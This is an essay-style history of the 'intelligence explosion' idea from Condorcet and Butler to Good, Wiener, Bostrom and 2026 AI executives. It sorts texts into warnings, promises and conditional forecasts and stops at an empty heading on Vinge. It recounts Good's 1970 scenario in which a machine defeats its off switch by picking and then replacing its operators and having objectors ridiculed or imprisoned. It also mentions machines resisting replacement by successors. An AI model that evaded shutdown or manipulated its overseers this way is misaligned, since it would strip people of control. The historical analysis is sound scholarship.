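# The intelligence explosion as warning and as promise: a history of the idea

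## The argument and its two possible endings

The intelligence explosion is a hypothetical rapid rise in machine intelligence that would begin once machines could design better machines, which then did the same. The British statistician I. J. Good, a wartime codebreaker who had worked with Alan Turing, named the idea in a 1965 paper. Other writers have since presented it as the end of the human race, as the end of disease and poverty, or as an event that could lead to either. For decades people discussed it mostly outside universities, in science fiction, on internet forums and at small workshops. By 2026 the heads of AI companies were discussing it in interviews. On a podcast of 6 December that year, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said humanity was "on the eve of the singularity" (Sanders, 2026, *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*). In the same conversation he asked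 for limits on how far machines may outgrow people.

### The argument in steps

Good started from what he called an ultraintelligent machine, one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human. The later and now standard word is superintelligence, meaning an intelligence far beyond the human level in nearly every field. From there the argument runs like this:

1. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
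2. So an ultraintelligent machine designs machines better than any person can.
3. If people built that machine, it can design one better than itself. Its best design beats the best that people can produce, and the machine itself is something that people produced.
4. The new machine is a better designer still, so it can repeat the step, and so can its successor. Human intelligence falls far behind.

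Step 4 depends on a hidden assumption, which the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) named the "proportionality thesis" when he rewrote the reasoning as formal premises in *The Singularity*. The thesis is that a gain in intelligence always brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every generation is 10 per cent more intelligent than its maker, 49 generations give more than a hundredfold gain, which is an explosion. Chalmers's own example of how the thesis could fail is that the gains halve each time, from 10 per cent to 5 to 2.5. Machines would then go on improving machines for ever without an explosion, because intelligence would never rise more than about 21 per cent above where it began.

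Chalmers's full version also covers the creation of such a machine, which Good took for granted. Its three premises are that there will be AI as intelligent as an average human, that soon afterwards there will be AI more intelligent than any human, and that soon after that there will be superintelligence, which he defines as at least as far above the most intelligent person as that person is above a mouse. By "soon" he means within decades, and he allows centuries for the first premise. Each premise also holds only "absent defeaters", his term for whatever keeps a system from using its ability to build other systems. Defeaters could include war, a shortage of resources, a ban on the research, or machines that do not want successors. Chalmers thought that a lack of will, or active prevention, was more likely to stop the process than any limit on intelligence.

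Good's loop cannot start until a machine surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Later versions of the argument require less. Chalmers noted that, in principle, the loop could start with a system well below the human level, provided it could improve itself or design a better successor. He also noted that a narrower skill, such as programming, could replace intelligence throughout the argument. This is close to what the AI industry now calls recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves the design of AI and each improvement helps to make the next. The relevant measure is then AI research automation, the share of AI development work that AI systems do themselves. *Inside the Race to Make AI Build Itself* (Booth, 2026) described Anthropic and OpenAI as racing to automate that work.

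The loop may also run through hardware. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes between software, chip technology and chip production. Forethought's researchers expect AI to take over the software work first, where the only long wait is for training a new model. Chip production probably comes last, because it requires building factories. If better software alone can keep progress accelerating, the explosion needs no new hardware and could be quick. Otherwise, its pace depends on how fast chips improve, and perhaps on how fast factories can be built.

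### One mechanism, two endings

These steps don't establish what the machines will aim at, who will own them or how everybody else will live, so a reader can accept the whole argument and still not know whether the outcome will be good.

Chalmers's formal version separates the self-amplifying ability, G, from any ability H that people care about for its own sake. His examples of H include doing science, creating weapons, taking over the world, bringing about world peace and being happy. G can explode without much growth in H if the two are only weakly connected, and he found the connection more plausible for science than for happiness. Even when H does grow, it can serve more than one purpose, since a system that can design any vaccine can presumably design the disease as well. Chalmers lists a cure for all known diseases among the possible benefits and an end to the human race among the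 dangers, and he declines to settle whether an explosion would be good or bad.

So an author who wants an ending has to add a premise, usually about the machines' aims. Good (1959) saw this in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, six years before his better-known paper. He wrote that the "explosion" might lead to "a Utopia or to the extermination of the human race", and he thought the important thing would be to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings". This task is now called alignment, which means making an AI system pursue the aims its makers or users intend.

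Someone who believes that great intelligence brings good aims can conclude from the mechanism alone that an intelligence explosion will end well. According to the orthogonality thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom named in 2012, almost any level of intelligence can instead go with almost any final goal. The thesis removes the guarantee of safety but doesn't imply disaster. The argument for existential risk, a risk of human extinction or of permanently destroying humanity's potential, requires further premises, which Bostrom set out at length in his book *Superintelligence* (2014).

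Journalists were reporting both endings long before that. In a magazine article, Darrach (1970) asked AI researchers about a machine that would reach genius level and keep improving. They agreed that it could "wipe out war and poverty". Some also feared that the same machine could become a Golem, the clay servant of Jewish legend that escapes its master's control, and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky doubted that limited human minds could control it.

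### Three meanings of "singularity"

Many writers call all this the technological singularity. Broadly, that is a point past which technological change is so fast or so strange that earlier ways of predicting human affairs fail. The breadth of the phrase has caused a good deal of trouble. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in an essay that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007) published, complained of "Singularity paste" and separated three ideas:

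- **Accelerating change.** Technology feeds on itself, so progress speeds up. In the strong form it follows curves smooth enough to give dates for future inventions. Yudkowsky's main example was Ray Kurzweil, the inventor whose book *The Singularity Is Near* appeared in 2005.
- **A limit to prediction.** Nobody can work out what a mind smarter than their own will do, just as nobody can foresee a chess computer's moves without playing at its level. This was the original sense, from the novelist Vernor Vinge.
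- **An explosion of intelligence.** This is Good's loop.

These ideas support one another in their mild forms but conflict in their strong ones. Someone who extends today's curve of computing power to 2099 is making the kind of forecast that the limit to prediction rules out. They are also assuming that progress will keep its old pace after much faster designers take over, which contradicts Good's loop.

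*Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) reserves "singularity" for the stricter mathematical sense of an infinite change in finite time, whereas an intelligence explosion needs only a rapid rise far beyond the human level. The infinite version comes from a thought experiment in which computers double in speed every two years until they are as clever as people and take over the design work. Their first doubling then takes two years, the next takes one, and the next takes six months, so infinitely many doublings would take only four years. Hutter expects the laws of physics to prevent this, but adds that computers could still improve a great deal before reaching those limits.

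Because "singularity" has so many meanings, people can announce it more than once. Altman said in July 2026 that it had arrived, according to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026), yet in December it was still said to be a day away. In an October speech to the International Monetary Fund's meeting, printed in Clark (2026), *Import AI 477*, Jack Clark of Anthropic said it was in its early stages. Sanders points out that the term has no agreed measurable threshold, so no observation could show which of these statements was right. "Intelligence explosion" is the safer term when the subject is the loop itself.

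Eden (2016) argues in *The Singularity Controversy* that people use "singularity" for two different events. In one, artificial minds overtake humanity, and the stories are often grim. The other, in which people merge with technology and become superintelligent themselves, free of disease and ageing, is usually told as a happy story. It appeals to transhumanists, who hold that people should use technology to go beyond the biological limits of human life. The Extropians, a libertarian transhumanist group active from the late 1980s, discussed the singularity mostly as something to welcome. If Eden is right, some optimists and pessimists had different events in mind and so were not disagreeing. That cannot be the whole explanation, because Good in 1959 and Darrach's researchers in 1970 described both good and bad endings that involved machines alone.

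### Warning, promise or conditional

This report compares texts from across seventy years by their framing, meaning the outcome an author leads readers to expect from the explosion, as distinct from the mechanism the author describes. A text is a warning if a reader who believed every word would expect disaster for people, and a promise if that reader would expect benefit. Machines taking control counts as disaster unless the author welcomes it. A text is conditional if its author says the outcome depends on something specific that is still undecided.

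The rule leaves some texts unlabelled. Luke Muehlhauser, writing on the forum LessWrong as lukeprog (2012), collected early passages on the subject in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, and two of them show that the mechanism and the framing can appear separately. In 1949 the mathematician John von Neumann argued that automata below a critical complexity can build only simpler automata, while above it the process can become "explosive", with each machine making others more complex than itself. He described nearly the whole mechanism but no outcome for people. Turing, in 1951, went directly to the outcome, saying that the machines would outstrip "our feeble powers" and at some stage take control. Under the rule, Turing's passage is a warning and von Neumann's has no label. The rule also leaves out people who doubt the mechanism itself, as Naam (2026) does in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*.

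Classifying a text as a warning or a promise requires reading all of it, because a partial quotation can change its meaning. Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, observes that people who quote Good's 1965 paper on the "last invention" usually drop his proviso about keeping the machine under control, which turns a conditional sentence into a promise. Chalmers's quotation also omits the proviso.

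Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, from March 2025, lists challenges that include new bioweapons, drone swarms and a takeover by whoever controls superintelligence. A reader who counted the dangers would call it a warning. But the list also includes opportunities, such as using AI to improve how society reasons. According to the paper, many of these challenges will not go well by default, "not unless we prepare in advance". It makes the outcome conditional on preparation, which it plainly treats as still possible.

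The line between warning and conditional is unclear. Few people would publish a warning if they thought nothing could be done, so most warnings include an "unless". In September 2026 Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic argued that automating AI research could set off an intelligence explosion, and they urged governments to act. Stan (2026), in *The window for action may close*, called this a warning in the headline, as most readers would. Under the rule it is narrowly conditional, because it implies that there is still time to act. Any count that depends on this boundary is therefore less reliable than one that depends on the difference between warning and promise.

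Different kinds of evidence also support different claims. A founding text shows what one author claimed on one date, while an archive can show how members of a group argued and changed their minds. A survey shows how many people in a population held a belief at the time, and a measurement is evidence about whether the mechanism is running, whatever people believed.

| Date | Text or event | Framing |
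|---|---|---|
| 1948–49 | Von Neumann on automata that build more complex automata | None, mechanism only |
| 1951 | Turing expects machines to take control | Warning |
| 1959 | Good on an "explosion" that ends in Utopia or extermination | Conditional |
| 1965 | Good's paper on the first ultraintelligent machine | Conditional |
| 1991 | The Extropians' mailing list opens | Mostly promise |
| 1993 | Vinge's essay *The Coming Technological Singularity* | Warning |
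| 2005 | Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* | Promise |
| 2014 | Bostrom's *Superintelligence* | Warning |
| March 2025 | Forethought on preparing for the explosion | Conditional |
| September 2026 | Hinton, Bengio and company scientists call on governments to act | Conditional, close to warning |
| December 2026 | Altman asks for limits on self-improving AI | Conditional |

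## What the mathematicians published, and Good's later change of mind

The first people to publish parts of the argument were mostly mathematicians. Some of them had worked together, but they reached different conclusions about the outcome. Turing and Good talked about intelligent machines and an automatic chess player at Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime codebreaking centre, according to Barrat, whose book on the dangers of AI includes a short biography of Good.

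### Von Neumann, Turing and a remembered conversation

Von Neumann wanted to know whether a machine can make something as complicated as itself. Machine tools make parts much simpler than themselves, which suggests that it can't. In a 1948 text that Muehlhauser excerpts in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, von Neumann guessed that this holds only at lower levels of complexity, and that more complex automata could reproduce themselves "or even construct higher entities". He extended that guess with the "explosive" chain in his 1949 lectures at the University of Illinois.

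Von Neumann was measuring complexity, though, and a more complex machine isn't necessarily a cleverer one. He also didn't say how fast the complexity would grow. A chain is explosive in his sense if each generation is more complex than the last, whether a generation takes a week or a century. Nor did he say in the 1948 text what would happen to people, so that text too has no label.

Turing's 1951 forecast included the speed and the ending that von Neumann had left out, but not the loop in which machines design their successors. He expected that once machines had begun to think, outstripping people "would not take long", and that they would take control. By Muehlhauser's account, Turing's machines get better by learning, and in the passage he quotes, none of them designs a successor. The passage is a warning, but Turing wrote it as a flat expectation, with little alarm.

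The origin of the word "singularity" is less well documented. In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam published a tribute to von Neumann, who had died the year before. In it, he recalled a conversation about the accelerating progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race". Many later readers have met this recollection in Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity*, which quotes it. Ulam was paraphrasing the conversation, and his sentence doesn't make clear who said what.

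Vinge doubted that von Neumann was talking about superhuman intelligence, and thought he had ordinary technical progress in mind. Ulam's wording also leaves the outcome uncertain. He wrote that human affairs "as we know them" could not continue beyond the singularity, which predicts only the end of their familiar form, and that could be good or bad. The sentence is therefore poor evidence for any claim about what von Neumann hoped or feared.

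### Danger without an explosion

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. In December 1959 he gave a lecture in Chicago, which *Science* printed the following May as *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960). In it he attacked the comforting assumption that a machine can produce only what somebody has put into it, and that people can therefore always step in and change its course.

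His counterexample was a program that played checkers. The simplest kind of game-playing machine scores each possible move using fixed weights for factors such as captured pieces and mobility, then plays the highest-scoring move. A learning machine also reviews the record of past games, calculates which weights would have fitted the wins better than the losses, and uses those weights from then on. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of this, such a program could clearly outplay its programmer. The programmer had chosen the factors but could not foresee how the machine would weigh them.

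Wiener thought two features made such machines dangerous. One was their speed. People may eventually be able to understand anything a machine does, but perhaps only long after the machine has finished. He compared this to a driver hitting a wall before having time to see it. With a fast enough machine, he wrote, "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off".

The other is literal obedience. If somebody programs a bottle factory for maximum productivity, it may bankrupt its owner with bottles he cannot sell before he learns that he should have stopped it six months earlier. Wiener's military example is a machine trained for nuclear war. Nobody could train it on real experience, because enough of that experience would probably have wiped out humanity first, so the trainers would have to use war games. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country really wants, the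 machine may win on points at the cost of national survival. He concluded that people had better be sure that the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really desire. Researchers would now call this the alignment problem.

Wiener also compared intelligent machines to slaves. An owner wants a slave to be intelligent enough to help but also obedient, and Wiener thought these two wishes conflict: "Complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together." He warned that as machines improve, the machine dominance that the Victorian novelist Samuel Butler had foreseen comes nearer.

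Wiener's article does not warn of an intelligence explosion, however. No machine in it designs another machine, and he expected the brain to remain better at some level of thought for a long time. He came closest to that idea when he ranked machines by how much of their own policy they can revise, and wrote that he saw no specific foreseeable limit to how far up that ranking engineers could go. But the dangers he described could come from machines less intelligent than people, such as the fast machine given a careless instruction in his bottle factory example.

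Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who had written the checkers program, published a rebuttal in *Science* later in 1960. He defended the assumption Wiener had attacked, that machines cannot originate anything, and held that any intentions a machine seems to have are its programmer's. A person could agree with Samuel and still worry about the bottle factory, because the fault there lies in what the programmer asked for.

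Marvin Minsky, also at MIT, brought self-improvement back into the discussion in 1966. *The Mind of the Machine* quotes his remarks about machines that improve until they cross a threshold, after which "the world will not be the same". He thought it unreasonable to suppose that machines could become nearly as intelligent as people "and then stop". This usefully adds to the mechanism the idea that human intelligence is not a natural ceiling. He left open whether people could keep some sort of control, adding "assuming that we would want to". He wrote that the presence of superior minds would change human aspirations "utterly", but did not indicate whether for better or worse. The remarks therefore get no label, although four years later, as Darrach reported, Minsky did doubt that people could keep control.

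### Good's versions before 1965

The earliest text in Muehlhauser's timeline with both the loop and its possible endings is Good's 1959 lecture for IBM. Good set a lower starting point there than in his famous paper, since the machine had only to be "good enough" to work on a better one and did not have to beat every person at everything. If such a machine were built, people would then hand over all the problems of science and technology to machines and would no longer need to work. Whether this brought utopia or extermination would depend, he wrote, on "how the problem is handled by the machines". On this view, the machines would decide the outcome, and people would influence it only through the aims they had given them.

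Good already had the idea of the explosion, under that name, in 1959, which is earlier than a common account puts it. Barrat dates the idea to 1962, two years after IBM asked Good to assess the Perceptron, an early neural network that learned to recognise simple visual patterns. He also suggests that Good may have been thinking about the crises of the 1960s, including the Cuban Missile Crisis and the assassination of President Kennedy.

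The dates fit Barrat's account poorly even for the 1965 paper. flyingpenguin's *Good 1964* transcribes Good's note on how he wrote it. He gave talks in October 1962 and January 1963, finished a first draft in April 1963, and slightly amended it in May 1964. Kennedy died in November 1963, after the first draft. Cold War fear may still explain the paper's urgent tone, but the crises Barrat lists came too late to have produced the idea.

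Good wrote about the social side in a chapter for *The Scientist Speculates*, a book he edited in 1962. In the passage that Barrat quotes, the machines give useful political and economic advice, which is needed to deal with problems they have caused. They have eliminated disease, which has led to overpopulation, and the efficient "low-grade robots" they designed have left too little work for people. Both problems result from the machines' success, and nobody in the passage loses control of anything. The passage leans towards promise, though it is thin evidence for how the whole chapter frames the subject.

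### The 1965 paper

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) begins, "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." Good was warning about a world without the machine, and the word "early" gave anyone who believed him a reason to hurry.

Good meant the paper to help people build an ultraintelligent machine. He wanted to "take more of the magic out of the brain" with a theory of how groups of neurons work together, which he adapted from the psychologist Donald Hebb. He expected the first such machine to use vast artificial neural circuitry, a good guess at a time when nobody could build it. He declined to guess what later machines would be like, since their designers would be cleverer than he was. He ended his summary with a joke that people would probably build "the deus ex machina" in their own image. The phrase means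 "god from the machine" and refers to the god some ancient playwrights lowered onto the stage to rescue the characters.

Good also had to explain why anyone should pay for such a machine. The British scientist B. V. Bowden had objected that there was no point in building a machine with the intelligence of a man, because it is easier to make human brains "by the usual method". Good agreed that a machine of ordinary ability would be uneconomical. But he thought it fairly probable that anyone who could build one could build an ultraintelligent machine for twice the money, and that this machine would then start the explosion. He wrote that Bowden had overlooked this. Good's answer depends on a guess about how ability rises with cost, and the doubling is its weak point. His argument doesn't require that exact figure, though, because a machine that makes every later invention would be worth far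 more than twice the price of a machine of ordinary ability.

He also considered that a machine might interrupt the loop by refusing to design its successor, for fear of being replaced. *Musing On AI From 1964* (Williams, 2026) highlights this part of the paper. Chalmers later included machines that do not want successors among his defeaters.

Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". This is an odd safeguard, because the people who build the machine do not know how to control it and must learn the method from the machine. That can work only if the machine is cooperative before anybody controls it, so Good needed the combination of high intelligence and obedience that Wiener had called contradictory. He did not explain in that sentence where the docility would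 come from, though in 1959 he had at least suggested giving the machines the aim of serving people.

Good's opening sentence is in tension with his proviso, because people may perish without the machine but may also lose control of it if they build it. He expected the machine to create social problems and perhaps to solve them, along with the older ones made by "microbes and men". He thought people would fear, respect and "perhaps even" love such machines. Good left open whether people could keep control, so his argument is conditional, but he urged them to go ahead more plainly in this paper than in his other conditional texts.

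### Why the off switch might not work

Good (1970), in *Some future social repercussions of computers*, sorted computers into thirteen generations, five of which had not yet arrived, and stressed both the promise and the dangers of an ultraintelligent machine. The dangers now had some detail. Some people had proposed to stand ready to switch off the power. In a passage that Muehlhauser reproduces in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, Good explained why that might fail:

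1. The machine recommends who should operate it.
2. It recommends that they get good pay, and it picks older men who would not worry about losing their jobs.
3. It replaces these operators with robots, so nobody is left at the switch.
4. It arranges for the public to laugh at the "neo-Luddites" who object, and calls them "Ludditeniks". If necessary, it later arranges for their imprisonment or execution.

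The machine does most of this by giving advice, without weapons, and a sensible manager might take its early advice. Wiener had worried that people would not know in time when to turn a machine off. Good's machine keeps the people who might turn it off comfortable, and then removes them. Good concluded that people must watch the "motivation" of machines, as they should with politicians.

The argument also weakens his own 1965 proviso, in which he imagined that people would ask the machine how to control it. A machine that could talk its way past its operators could presumably also give a convincing but useless answer, which people could not easily tell from a good one.

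Good wanted somebody to start an association to consider the matter, and he hoped that there would be a thorough discussion of the implications and safeguards by 1980. He did not claim that the machine was imminent, but he argued that even a small chance of getting one soon justified the effort, because the effects would be so enormous, "good or bad". The proposal attracted almost no attention at the time. In the same paper he mentioned a scheme for "press-button peace", which would rest on computerised cooperation between countries, so in 1970 he could still imagine governments cooperating through computers to prevent a catastrophe.

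One passage makes it hard to describe Good as simply worried or hopeful. He wrote that if the machines took over and people became extinct, and if machines cannot be conscious, the result would be "a zombie world", busy and complicated but with nobody there to find it interesting. He gave it a value of zero. He thought many human societies, in which most people lived in misery while a few lived in luxury, had a value below zero, so the zombie world would be preferable to them. He could therefore predict human extinction without regarding it as the worst possible result. Still, in the paper as a whole he asks people to prepare for an outcome that could go either way, and the paper is conditional, closer to a warning than anything he had published before.

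Good returned to the control problem in 1982 and proposed the same kind of solution as in 1965. He noted that philosophers had failed to settle the questions of ethics in 2,500 years, and that engineers might need the answers before they could design an ethical machine. He did not rule out building the ultraintelligent machine first and then asking it for the answers. The off-switch argument applies here too, because people would be asking for moral instruction from a machine whose morals they had not yet checked.

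### Quoting half of Good

Few writers quote more than a little of the 1965 paper. In November 2026, the blogger Jeff Kaufman wrote in a LessWrong post, *Reading Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (jefftk, 2026), that he had only ever seen people cite it for a single paragraph, so he read the whole thing. That paragraph defines the ultraintelligent machine and predicts the explosion. The sentence about survival comes earlier in the paper, so people who quote only the famous paragraph leave it out.

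The proviso is different because it is the second half of a sentence whose first half people want to quote, so anyone who leaves it out has either decided to cut it or copied from someone who did. An online library's page of quotations from Good ends the sentence at "make", replacing his comma with a full stop and leaving no ellipsis to mark the cut. History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* ends it in the same place. Bostrom, in *Superintelligence*, kept the proviso but began the quotation at the definition. Williams, in his column, called the survival sentence a "bold thesis" and did not mention control.

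These choices leave readers with four different Goods:

| Survival sentence | Proviso | Quoted this way by | What a reader would take from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Kaufman, Barrat | Conditional: people need the machine soon and must be able to control it |
| Yes | No | Williams, the page of quotations from Good | Promise: the machine saves humanity |
| No | Yes | Bostrom | Conditional: everything turns on control |
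| No | No | History of Information | Promise, but a fainter one: nobody needs to invent anything again |

Omitting the proviso does the more obvious damage. Omitting the survival sentence is harder to notice because the framing keeps the same label, but it leaves out the danger of waiting. In Bostrom's version Good is a careful man thinking about control, and a reader might suppose that he would have favoured going slowly, whereas in Williams's version he is in a hurry.

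Leaving out the word "need" can also turn the passage into a threat. Good wrote about the last invention that people "need ever make", which is a remark about leisure. Barrat called his book *Our Final Invention: Artificial Intelligence and the End of the Human Era*, and without "need" the phrase suggests that nobody will be around to invent anything else. Kaufman also uses the phrase as a warning, writing that making our "last invention" gives up our influence over the future.

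Barrat says that the survival sentence and the proviso "almost always get left out". Kaufman's experience supports him on the survival sentence. Barrat probably overstates how often the proviso is cut, since Bostrom kept it, and so did Kaufman when he quoted the paragraph he was used to seeing. But these are only a few examples, and nobody has published a proper count. Good also left out the proviso himself. In another passage on that page of quotations from Good, he calls it more probable than not that somebody will build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century and that it will be "the last invention that man need make", with no condition attached. So a writer who drops the proviso may be careless, but Good did make the claim without it.

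Kaufman was mainly interested in Good's sentence making human survival depend on haste. It "reads very differently now", he wrote. He takes Good to have feared that people would kill themselves off without the machine, and points to a later line in which the machine gives the human race "a good chance of surviving". Kaufman's own view is close to the opposite. He sees haste as the danger and thinks the companies now trying to automate AI research are far too likely to get everybody killed, and he had been at a protest the day before.

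### "Survival" becomes "extinction"

Good had reached much the same conclusion by 1998. That year the IEEE Computer Society gave him its Computer Pioneer Award and asked him for a biography. He playfully wrote it in the third person, but nobody read it out at the ceremony.

Barrat found out about it more than a decade later. After Good died in 2009, Barrat went to Blacksburg, Virginia, where Good had taught statistics since 1967, to talk to people who had known him. Leslie Pendleton, who had become Good's assistant in 1980 and remained his close friend, told Barrat that Good had changed his mind about the intelligence explosion, but said she would have to look through his papers. On Barrat's last day in town she remembered the occasion and gave him a copy of the biography, along with other papers he had asked for. Barrat thinks she was probably the only person who knew the biography existed.

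In it Good quoted the 1965 opening, described it as his words "during the Cold War", and wrote that he "now suspects that 'survival' should be replaced by 'extinction'". He explained that "because of international competition, we cannot prevent the machines from taking over". He added that people are lemmings, which in popular legend follow one another over cliffs. Then he repeated his old joke about a deus ex machina made in the image of man. In 1965 the joke had been about a rescuer, but after the remark about lemmings it sounds less hopeful.

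Taken literally, "The extinction of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine" means that people are safe if they build the machine late or never. Good plainly meant that the machine would cause extinction, and in the next sentence he says the takeover can't be prevented anyway, because of competition. Here he offers people no way to avoid extinction, whereas in all his earlier texts on the subject he left them something to do, whether that was choosing the machines' aims, building a docile machine or founding an association.

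His reason concerns the people who build the machines more than the machines. A country that holds back gains nothing if its rivals carry on, so each carries on. Good did not spell this out, but a writer named Cade had published a fuller version in 1966, which Muehlhauser includes in *AI Risk & Opportunity*. Cade argued that any country that paid for a superhuman machine would want to use it to the full. Its leaders could restrict the machine's information and get worse advice, or leave it unrestricted and in effect hand over the government. The other major countries would then have to hand over their own governments or submit to the countries that had. Good's reason was therefore an old one by 1998, but he had come to believe it more strongly. He had discussed press-button peace in 1970, and he no longer expected countries to cooperate.

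The note is fairly strong evidence of what Good thought. He wrote it himself, in response to his own most emphatic sentence, and he had no obvious reason to say something he did not believe. Pendleton also remembered his change of mind before she found the document. But she is the source of both the memory and the copy, and the only published account comes from an author who had his own argument to make about AI and who ended the chapter by announcing that he and Good now agreed. The text is a few playful sentences in a biographical sketch, where Good wrote that he "suspects" and gave a single clause of argument.

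The official version of the paper did not change. In March 2005 Virginia Tech, Good's university, reissued it as a technical report, and the abstract in the university's catalogue still opens with the "survival" sentence. This is weak evidence against the note, because a reprint normally keeps the original wording and the catalogue entry does not show whether Good, then in his late eighties, had any part in the reissue.

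Julius Lukasiewicz had reversed Good's sentence in print before Good did. He wrote in 1974 that human survival may depend on building the machine early, "or the ultraintelligent machine may take over and render the human race redundant". He stated both possibilities without pursuing either.

Barrat calls the note a U-turn. He had always grouped Good with optimists such as Kurzweil because his reading of the 1965 paper focused mainly on its first sentence. The change is smaller when compared with everything else Good had written. Good had named the extermination of the human race as a possible result in 1959, and in 1970 he had described how a machine might bring about a takeover. He had known the danger all along, but he stopped believing that people would do anything about it. His earlier view, which was conditional rather than a promise, became a warning.

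### Did the idea begin as a warning?

The idea of an intelligence explosion did not begin as a warning, although the fear that machines will outgrow people and take charge did. That fear is older than any of these authors, as Wiener acknowledged when he cited Butler. Von Neumann published the closest idea to an intelligence explosion before 1959, but he did not say what the outcome would be. When Good described an outcome, he gave two possibilities.

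Most of these early passages come from a timeline that Muehlhauser compiled to trace ideas about AI as a potential catastrophe. One reader complained under his post that he had cherry-picked people who believed in the danger and ignored the sceptics. The timeline contains no plain warning from von Neumann or the early Good about machines designing better machines. Muehlhauser's selection bias makes this absence stronger evidence that they never wrote one, because he would have had every reason to include it.

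In his published accounts of the explosion, Good kept returning to the machines' aims or their docility, so the idea didn't begin as a promise either. The 1962 passage comes close to one, as does the first sentence of the 1965 paper on its own. In 1970 he gave the dangers more attention than before. His only unconditional warning about the explosion was the 1998 note, which sat among his papers until Barrat published it, so it can't have influenced anyone who wrote about the subject in the meantime.

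## Essays and fiction from Butler to Bill Joy

Good wrote mostly for other specialists. General readers met the same hopes and fears in newspapers, magazines and novels, some of them much older than the computer. These sources are reliable evidence of which ideas were available by a given date, but not of how many people believed them, because people can buy a magazine without being persuaded by it and novelists need not believe what they write.

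### Condorcet's promise and Butler's warning

The French mathematician Nicolas de Condorcet wrote his history of human progress while hiding from arrest during the Terror, and he died in prison in 1794. In its last chapter, *10th Epoch. Future Progress of Man*, he promised that progress would continue. Some people thought it must stop once mastering existing knowledge took up all human powers. He replied that people also keep finding simpler ways to state what they know, so ordinary students can later learn what once took exceptional effort. In mechanics, more force means less speed, but he thought that better methods increase "both the force and the rapidity" of discovery. He also asked whether a growing population might one day outrun its food supply, but he wasn't alarmed, because he expected people by then to care more about happiness than about the number of births.

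Prasad (2019), in *Nicolas de Condorcet and the First Intelligence Explosion Hypothesis*, credits Condorcet with the whole idea of an intelligence explosion. The evidence is a loop in which science improves education and education improves science, together with Condorcet's jury theorem about groups voting on a question with a true or false answer. If each person judges independently and is right 60 per cent of the time, the majority in a group of 11 is right about 75 per cent of the time, and in a group of 101 about 98 per cent. Better-informed people make better group decisions, and those decisions improve education and health, which produces a larger and better-informed population.

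Prasad calls the approach to certainty "Condorcet's singularity", which is a loose use of the word, because a probability climbing towards 100 per cent slows down as it gets close, while an explosion speeds up. Condorcet also said that his argument would work even if human faculties stayed as they were, though he hoped they would improve. His idea is closer to what Yudkowsky calls accelerating change, with people involved at every step of the loop.

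In June 1863 Samuel Butler, a sheep farmer in New Zealand who had been reading Darwin, published a warning about machines under the name Cellarius. *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to The Press of Christchurch, argued that people were breeding their own successors by making machines ever more self-regulating, and that machines would one day hold "the real supremacy over the world". Butler therefore wanted people to destroy every machine at once, and added that if this was already impossible, human servitude had begun.

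Between his forecast and his call to arms, Butler describes a comfortable life under the machines. He thought they would treat people as people treat horses and dogs, and that people would probably be better off than before. The machines would have good reason to be kind, since they would need people to feed them, repair them and produce their young. Muehlhauser's excerpt in *AI Risk & Opportunity* omits this part. The letter is still a warning, because Butler ends by rejecting this comfortable life. But people do nearly all the designing in it, and Butler joked that the courtship of steam engines was still a long way off, so it isn't a warning of an intelligence explosion.

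Butler went from warning to promise and back in nine years. *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a history of early ideas about self-reproducing machines, covers two later texts by him. In 1865 he described machines as extra limbs that improve the people who use them. In his 1872 novel *Erewhon*, he portrayed them as parasites that exploit people's preference for material comfort.

The same history describes an 1879 chapter by George Eliot in which an optimist argues with a pessimistic narrator. The narrator imagines machines that repair and reproduce themselves and replace people entirely, with "no consciousness there even to enjoy the silence". The idea of the zombie world that Good described in 1970 therefore dates back to at least 1879.

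### Machines that build their replacements

Von Neumann came closest to Good's loop among the mathematicians, but John W. Campbell's science fiction story *The Last Evolution* (1932) had come closer sixteen years earlier. In the story, machines do all the work and the human population has fallen from nearly ten billion to two million. Aliens invade with a beam that kills every living thing but leaves machines unharmed. The machines pool their knowledge in a new brain, F-1, which they build in a day. F-1 takes a hint about hydrogen from a human scientist and builds F-2, a smaller machine with a better source of energy. F-2 then builds a machine to rule the others.

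F-1 wrecks its own generators in the effort. F-2 could repair it but decides against it because "my type is better", and dissolves it. Good later wondered whether a machine might refuse to design its successor for fear of being replaced. Campbell's F-1 has no such fear, although F-2's treatment of it suggests the fear would be reasonable.

Campbell's story fits the three labels badly. Boing Boing's *In 1932, John W. Campbell imagined machines outliving humanity* recounts that the narrator is a machine looking back on human extinction. But aliens kill the humans, and the machines fight to save their makers. Late in the story, one of the last two men alive calls the machines "the children of men". The story added an attitude as well as a mechanism, because an author who regards machines as heirs can describe the end of humanity without writing a warning.

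D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966) is a warning that brings in politics. As Muehlhauser summarises it, the United States and the Soviet Union race to develop superintelligent computers, and one of the computers improves itself until it can take control of the planet. Campbell's machines improve because enemies attack from outside, whereas rivalry between human governments is enough to start the process in Jones's novel. Good gave such rivalry as the reason for his own pessimism 32 years later.

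### Vinge's wall across the future

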